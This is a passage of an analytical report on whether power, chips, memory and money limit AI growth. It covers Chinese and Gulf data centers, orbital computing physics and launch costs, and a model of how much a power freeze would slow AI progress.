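| IT power | 1.25 GW | 3.1 GW |

With a cooling factor of 1.4, the Chinese site would need about 2.6 GW more power than Colossus 2. Every two weeks of construction in 2025 added enough wind and solar in China to supply that much. At $56 per MWh, the extra power would cost about $1.3 billion a year, which is small for a site worth tens of billions.

The chips are the problem. Huawei had sold only 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, less than half of what the site would need. All of them together would have 47% of Colossus 2's capacity and draw about 1.4 GW of IT power. A country's computing capacity is

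the smaller of (chips × speed per chip) and (power × speed per watt).

More power raises only the second term. It can make up for inefficient chips, but it can't replace chips that nobody has made.

Chinese chip output is unlikely to catch up soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei in 2026. Export controls restrict Huawei's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available. Chinese memory production should narrow that gap to 11 times by 2028, but by then each gigabyte in an Nvidia chip will support nine times as much computing as one in a Huawei chip. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's.

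The Council on Foreign Relations goes further and argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That doesn't fit Epoch AI's estimate of 4%, from which a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to four times Nvidia's 2026 output. For both to be right, Nvidia's output would have to grow more than eightfold in a year.

Chinese companies are already planning sites larger than their chip supply can fill quickly. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. Filling it with 910Cs would take half to three quarters of all those sold by March. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek is building a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia and plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference, but the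 schedule depends on Huawei's production. At the ratios Epoch AI expects for Horinger's next building, those chips would draw less than 0.3 GW and provide about as much computing as Horinger has today. Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

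Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

Foreign chips would increase China's AI computing capacity much faster than more power plants would. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would be about a third of the country's total. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing capacity than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 draws about as much power as an H100, so three million would need around 4 GW of IT power, which China could probably supply. Whether China's electricity relaxes the limit on AI therefore depends mostly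 on US export policy and on Chinese memory factories.

### The Gulf's plans and the war

The largest project in the Gulf is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW site that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. In return for access to Nvidia chips, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers.

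The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its AI data center plan (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The first phase would go ahead with more protection, while the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

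By early December, G42's data center company had finished two buildings and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. They will hold the first 200 MW, or 4%, of the campus's planned capacity.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the war has not changed the Gulf's advantages. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), he counts 5,208 Iranian drones up to May 6, of which defenders stopped about 95%, and concludes that protecting data centers is feasible. But the odds are worse for a single valuable target. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attack with 20 of them has a

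1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

chance of at least one hit. Dispersing the campus limits what one hit can destroy, and with enough fiber between the sites it need not slow training much.

Soliman also says the Gulf has the cheapest energy on the planet. Epoch AI disputes this in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), citing a researcher who found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Soliman's case for the Gulf's location is weaker still. A request from South Asia takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel to the Gulf and back, compared with 150–200 to the US East Coast. The difference matters for some services, but it is small next to the several seconds a chatbot often takes to write an answer, or the hours an agent can work.

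The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8–10 GW of AI capacity. If all of it were running by mid-2030, it would be 5–11% of the 93–147 GW that AI companies worldwide would have at their present rate of expansion. Epoch AI doubts the Gulf was ever going to host more than about 10% of AI data centers, because its economies are small. Financing is also far from complete. The Saudi company Humain plans more than 6 GW and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would buy less than 0.1 GW.

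### What the war did to energy and investment

The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to most shipping. This cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), and gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70% by April. US prices stayed stable because American LNG terminals were already exporting all they could, so foreign buyers couldn't bid for more US gas.

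Iran attacked Qatar's main LNG plant in March, and about 17% of the country's LNG capacity was still offline in September, according to Gnana (2026), in *Qatar LNG won’t return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say*. The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reports that Qatar suspended shipments to major Asian and European buyers into early December. In November, the IEA called the crisis the "largest threat" to energy security in history, according to Gulf Times' *Mideast crisis 'largest threat' to energy security ever* (2026).

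Epoch AI expected little effect on chip production, even though Taiwan, South Korea and Japan get 30–40% of their electricity from gas. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. The Gulf also supplies a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, but chipmakers can outbid most other buyers.

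New data centers in Europe and Asia are more exposed. At the 11 cents per kWh that Taiwanese industry pays, electricity for a gigawatt site costs $0.96 billion a year. If its price rose as much as gas did, the site's total yearly cost would rise by

0.7 × 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 6) ≈ 10%.

Epoch AI thinks an increase of 10–20% could be enough to stop some projects. Those projects might move to the United States and join the queue for grid connections, so the war has probably made the American power shortage slightly worse.

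Gulf investment matters more to AI companies than Gulf data centers do. That investment reportedly totals $300 billion. Lost oil and gas exports leave the region's governments with less to invest, but Epoch AI estimates that the Gulf puts only tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while worldwide AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion. In March, the UAE and Saudi Arabia said they did not plan to change their investment strategies.

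### The case for orbit

A satellite can follow the line between day and night around the Earth and stay in sunlight almost all the time. Sunlight is also about 36% stronger above the atmosphere than in the standard test for solar panels. Compared with an average American solar plant, which produces 25% of its full output, a panel in orbit generates

1.36 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 5.4 times as much electricity.

A data center in orbit needs hardly any batteries and no grid connection, land or local consent. Generating a gigawatt there takes about 3.3 square kilometers of panels that convert 22% of sunlight. A solar farm supplying a steady gigawatt in PJM's region would cover about 80 square kilometers.

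Companies have done little in orbit compared with what they propose. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. The same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, under which it aims to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites.

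### Shedding a gigawatt of heat

On the ground, air or water carries a chip's heat away, but a satellite can only radiate it. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates

power per square meter = ε × σ × T⁴,

where σ is 5.67×10^-8 and ε, the emissivity, is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 45°C, or 318 K, each side of a flat panel gives off

0.9 × 5.67×10^-8 × 318⁴ ≈ 520 watts per square meter.

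Both sides together radiate 1,040 watts, so a gigawatt needs about 0.96 square kilometers of panels. Because of the fourth power, hotter radiators can be much smaller:

| Radiator temperature | Area for 1 GW, both sides radiating |
|---|---|
| 20°C | 1.3 km² |
| 45°C | 0.96 km² |
| 60°C | 0.80 km² |
| 80°C | 0.63 km² |

These areas assume that the radiators stay edge-on to the sun and absorb no heat from the Earth, so real ones would need to be somewhat larger. The International Space Station's main cooling system can shed about 70 kW, roughly half the heat of one GB200 rack. Still, a data center satellite's radiators would need less than a third of the area of its solar panels, so cooling makes the satellite heavier but doesn't rule out data centers in orbit.

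### Launch cost, radiation and repair

Weight matters because it sets the launch bill. Suppose the satellites weigh 20 kg per kilowatt, including chips, solar panels and radiators. A gigawatt then weighs 20,000 tonnes, and launching it costs

at $1,500 per kg: $30 billion
at $200 per kg: $4 billion.

The higher price is about what a fully loaded Falcon Heavy rocket costs per kilogram. At that price, the money spent on launches could build a gigawatt data center on the ground, chips included. Google's researchers think launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. Launching would then cost $0.8 billion a year when spread over five years, compared with $0.53 billion a year for grid electricity in Texas. A developer facing a long wait for power might pay that, but it would also have to buy the satellites.

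SpaceX has proposed satellites that weigh 10 kg per kilowatt, which would halve the launch cost. A GB200 rack alone weighs about 10 kg per kilowatt, so SpaceX would have to make the computing hardware much lighter to leave any weight for solar panels and radiators.

The engineer Andrew McCalip, who published one of the few independent cost models, estimated in early 2026 that a gigawatt of capacity in orbit would cost about $42 billion, almost three times as much as on the ground. The ground figure must leave out most of the chips, because they alone cost more than that. Adding the same chips to both figures would shrink the ratio, but orbit would still cost tens of billions of dollars more.

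Radiation in orbit can flip bits in memory and gradually damage chips. Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam, and the memory, its most sensitive part, began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose expected over five years behind shielding. That is encouraging for low orbits, but during a long training run, operators would still need to catch the occasional flipped bit before it damages the model.

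Repair is a harder problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, on about 16,000 H100s, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Technicians on the ground can replace a broken part within hours. An operator in orbit would have to launch spare chips from the start or accept losing computing capacity every month. When the surviving chips become outdated, their solar panels and radiators burn up in the atmosphere with them, whereas a building on the ground can take newer racks.

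## Could energy supply slow AI progress?

Power shortages are already delaying some data centers, but they probably won't slow AI progress much before 2030. Chip production and financing could limit growth at about the same time. If the power available for training stopped growing, AI would at first progress at about 65% of its former pace, according to a simple calculation. The pace would then keep falling, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

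### The case that power will run short

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one campus of 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power, linked US sites with 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays within each training step | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

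Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected power to limit developers first, and chip production next.

Training runs are still far below that limit. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use more than 200 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, so the largest run would have to grow by a factor of 3.5 each year to reach that size by the end of 2030. Between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, it grew by a factor of only 1.7 each year. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 9×10^27 FLOP, slightly less than the lowest estimate for a single campus. But most AI power goes to inference and experiments, so the industry could run short of power long before power limits a single run.

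NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, which it attributes to a shortage of electrical equipment. The figure doesn't separate delays from cancellations, though a project delayed until 2027 still adds capacity.

The think tank CSIS makes the broadest version of the argument. Its "Watt's Law" holds that AI capability scales with

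available power × system-wide efficiency,

where efficiency means useful output, such as tokens, per joule. CSIS calls this a rule of thumb and not a law of physics, but still concludes that power is now the significant binding constraint on AI progress. It cites ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, as telling investors that "energy use could set a ceiling on training capability". ASML was also making a case for better chips, which its customers need its machines to produce.

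Watt's Law is close to a definition, since output always equals power times output per unit of power. It doesn't show that power is the binding constraint unless efficiency will also grow too slowly to make up for a shortage. That may be true of chip efficiency, which improves only about 40% a year, but it is much less clear for algorithmic efficiency.

### The case that power will be sufficient until 2030

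Epoch AI changed its emphasis in December 2025, arguing that power would add months, not years, to construction times in the United States. It assumed that American AI data centers would need 100 GW by 2030 and looked for ways to supply it. US electricity supply and demand had both barely grown for decades, and real prices had stayed flat. Epoch AI took this as a sign that supply had barely grown because the country didn't need more power plants, rather than because it couldn't build them.

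The table adds up the energy supply from the main sources for 2026–2030. The gas figure is based on the production plans of two large turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens, and on the assumption that the US share of each company's turbines matches the US share of its revenue, about 40% for GE Vernova and 20% for Siemens.

| Source | Total | Adjustment | Usable for data centers and other new demand |
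|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 246 GW worldwide | 72 GW to the US, 80% reliable at peak | 57 GW |
| Solar | 200 GW | One fifth counts as steady supply | 40 GW |
| Flexible load | 76 GW | None | 76 GW |
| Total | | | 173 GW |

About 15 GW of the 100 GW was already running at the end of 2025, if half of the world's AI capacity was in the United States. AI would need another 85 GW, or about half of the total. Factories, electric vehicles and replacements for old power plants would compete for the rest. AI companies can outbid most of these users because electricity is a small part of their costs.

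Flexible load is the weak point, because the 76 GW figure is an upper estimate. Without flexible load, AI would need almost 90% of the new gas and solar supply, which is implausible unless manufacturers build more turbines than they planned. Epoch AI expects they could, since planned investment in gas equipment is small compared with spending on chips. It also counts on off-grid solar and, later, geothermal plants, which it thinks could add 40 GW by 2035.

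The evidence so far fits a delay of months. Three of the five sites that Epoch AI expected to pass 1 GW by July 2026 had done so by early December. World AI capacity still grew by an estimated 14–26 GW in 2026. The year 2028 will be a harder test because the largest sites planned for then fall well short of the trend.

### How delays affect growth

A delay that stays the same length reduces capacity once but does not change its growth rate. Suppose that the power of the largest sites would grow 2.3 times a year without delays. If every site opens six months late, capacity at any date is lower by a factor of

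2.3^0.5 ≈ 1.5.

It still grows 2.3 times a year, half a year behind schedule.

A delay that keeps getting longer does slow growth. If the wait increases by s years every year, capacity grows by a factor of

2.3^(1 − s) a year.

The typical wait for a new US power plant grew by about 0.18 years a year between 2015 and 2024. If data centers' delays lengthened at that rate, growth would fall from 2.3 to 2.0 times a year. Growth could also slow if larger sites take longer to build, even where electricity is plentiful. Whether delays keep getting longer therefore matters more than Epoch AI's claim that they will be short.

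### Chips and memory

A chip shortage could limit AI before power does. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the constraints on chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to a processor. The IEA also expects memory shortages to slow the growth of data centers.

Chips sitting unused in warehouses would suggest that power is the scarcer resource, while finished buildings standing empty would suggest that chips are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to install hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. Chips at CoreWeave were apparently not waiting long for electricity. The price of renting a chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, which shows that computing was scarce, but a shortage of either chips or power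 could have caused this.

Chipmakers can still increase the supply of AI chips by using factory space that now makes chips for phones and other products. One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Once AI chips fill most of that space, growth will depend on building new factories. Another commenter in the same discussion expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028.

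### The leading labs' share of computing

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The estimate is tentative because it depends on how many of the chips sold by then were running. The leading labs' capacity can therefore grow faster than the world's if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's grew threefold in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

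Leading AI labs can't expand their computing capacity faster than the world's total for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with 20% of the world's capacity and increase their share by about a third each year. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their capacity can grow only about as fast as the world's.

If the world's capacity were still tripling every year, the labs' growth would slow from fourfold to threefold. To keep it at fourfold, the whole industry would have to speed up. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year, spending would have to grow

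4 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.9 times a year.

Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means $2.9 trillion in 2028 and $8.2 trillion, or roughly 6% of the world's economic output, in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. The growth of the labs' computing is therefore likely to slow around the end of the decade, even if there is enough electricity.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

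Vladimir Nesov reached a similar conclusion by looking at the cost of single training systems. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he estimated that their computing speed was growing 3.55 times a year, from the cluster of 2022 that trained GPT-4 to the Abilene site planned for 2026. Better chips for the money accounted for 1.4 times a year, and higher spending for the rest. If spending continued to grow at its recent rate, a leading system would cost

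about $25 billion in 2026
$140 billion in 2028
$770 billion in 2030.

Nesov considered the 2028 system "borderline plausible" but thought nobody would pay for the 2030 one unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, computing grows only 1.4 times a year. Systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take

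log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22 years,

until about 2050.

He expected text to run out as well. A model trained on 5×10^28 FLOP could need 1,400 trillion tokens if it used only a small part of its parameters for each token. The largest disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion. Developers would have to repeat a dataset of that size 35 times, but they can repeat text only about five times with little loss.

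Commenters thought the slowdown would be milder. One estimated later growth at 1.56 times a year, with chip production growing 1.3 times and chips improving 1.2 times. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Another pointed out that competition could cut chipmakers' profit margins and make computing cheaper. Nesov replied that this would happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

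His forecast for Abilene was good. He expected 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips by 2026, and the site has about 403,000, though it cost slightly more than he thought. But training runs have grown more slowly than he expected. He calculated that Abilene could train a model with 4×10^27 FLOP, over four times what was used for GPT-6 Astra. For now, revenue has been strong enough to keep spending rising. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

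Nesov's argument is weakest on reinforcement learning. In 2025, he saw no public evidence that it usefully scaled beyond a modest amount of training, and he suspected that it mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and other changes in method.

### How much progress comes from algorithms?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier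 without using more than that in a single training run.

Such a run needs little power. At 40% utilization, 100,000 Blackwell chips could do 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days. Spread over 100 days, the same work would take 11,600 chips and

11,600 × 2.93 kW ≈ 34 MW,

or 3% of Abilene's power. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but even at 10% utilization the run would need less than 140 MW.

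Kaplan's data also show capability rising without better pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had lower pretraining loss. The main difference was reinforcement learning, which also uses compute, so these comparisons don't measure algorithmic progress alone.

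The statement comes from one company, Anthropic, which published no compute figures for individual models. It covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov noted in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so other developers may need more compute.

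Outside evidence also supports this. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

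A broader measurement of algorithmic progress covers many companies. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and looked for the values that best fit

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues then compared capability with training compute and found that developers needed about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability.

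Other estimates vary widely. An older one, based on pretraining from 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looked efficient by comparison. A sixfold gain is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the true figure could easily be half or several times that.

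### What a power freeze would cost

These estimates make it possible to calculate roughly what would happen if the power for training stopped growing. Suppose training compute grows 4.5 times a year and algorithms become six times as efficient. Together they multiply "effective compute", the amount of training that the old algorithms would have needed for the same result, by

4.5 × 6 = 27 times a year.

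With power frozen, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4 times a year:

1.4 × 6 = 8.4 times a year.

Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute is multiplied by ten, so the fair comparison is between logarithms:

log 8.4 ÷ log 27 ≈ 0.65.

If the power available for AI stopped growing, progress would continue at 65% of its former pace. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. If the index follows effective compute, that rate would fall to about 9 points a year under a power freeze.

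The result depends on the growth rates:

| Compute growth before the freeze | Efficiency gain | Effective compute before | Effective compute after | Pace kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year | 3 times | 13.5 times | 4.2 times | 55% |
| 4.5 times a year | 6 times | 27 times | 8.4 times | 65% |
| 4.5 times a year | 16 times | 72 times | 22 times | 73% |
| 1.7 times a year | 6 times | 10.2 times | 8.4 times | 92% |

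The last row uses the growth from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra. If the largest runs are growing that slowly, a freeze would hardly change the present pace, because algorithms already account for most progress. Their share in that row is 77%, close to the estimate of 60–80% in *My picture of the present in AI*.

Companies could also delay the effects. GPT-6 Astra's training run drew about 0.29 GW, while OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, so a lab could move power from other work to training. It could also rent capacity from others. But if the leading labs started with a quarter of the world's AI computing and wanted to keep growing fourfold a year, their share would have to multiply by 2.9 each year and would reach 100% after about 16 months.

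### Why better algorithms need computing too

The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving sixfold per year after the freeze. They probably wouldn't, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

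software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labor includes work by AI systems. Suppose research compute would have grown 4.5 times a year but now grows only 1.4 times. After one year, software progress would be running at

(1.4 ÷ 4.5)^0.45 ≈ 0.59

of the rate it would otherwise have had. The gap widens every year:

| Time since the freeze | Efficiency gain per year | Overall pace of progress |
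|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 times | 65% |
| 1 year | 2.9 times | 42% |
| 2 years | 1.9 times | 29% |
| 3 years | 1.4 times | 21% |

This probably overstates how quickly progress would slow, because researchers would have more untested ideas to choose from and could pick their experiments more carefully. A commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding chips and staff. By the formula, it would halve in 1.3 years even though chips kept improving. If AI systems take over more of the research, labor could also grow fast enough to offset part of the loss, but those systems need power too.

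Researchers disagree about how much AI labor can do without more compute. METR tentatively attributed 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that the company would have expanded its research compute to keep up with its faster researchers, which lowers the share to less than half. If he is right, a power shortage would hold back automated research more than METR's figure implies.

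Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a method that saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If runs stopped growing, developers would miss the larger gains from such methods. Part of the sixfold yearly gain may have come from using these methods in larger and larger runs. Davidson thinks the effect is small given how companies probably measure algorithmic progress, but no company has published the data needed to check this.

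*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives another estimate of how much research compute matters. It proposes deliberately slowing AI by limiting capabilities research to 15% of AI companies' compute from January 2027. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. In their example of a company today, capabilities research takes 64% of compute. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting that share to 15% would lower software progress to about 52% of its current rate.

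A company short of power would instead try to protect its research, but in the same example, serving customers takes only 19% of compute. Moving all of that to research would increase research compute by 30%. This would offset less than three months of the growth lost to a power freeze and leave the company without customers.
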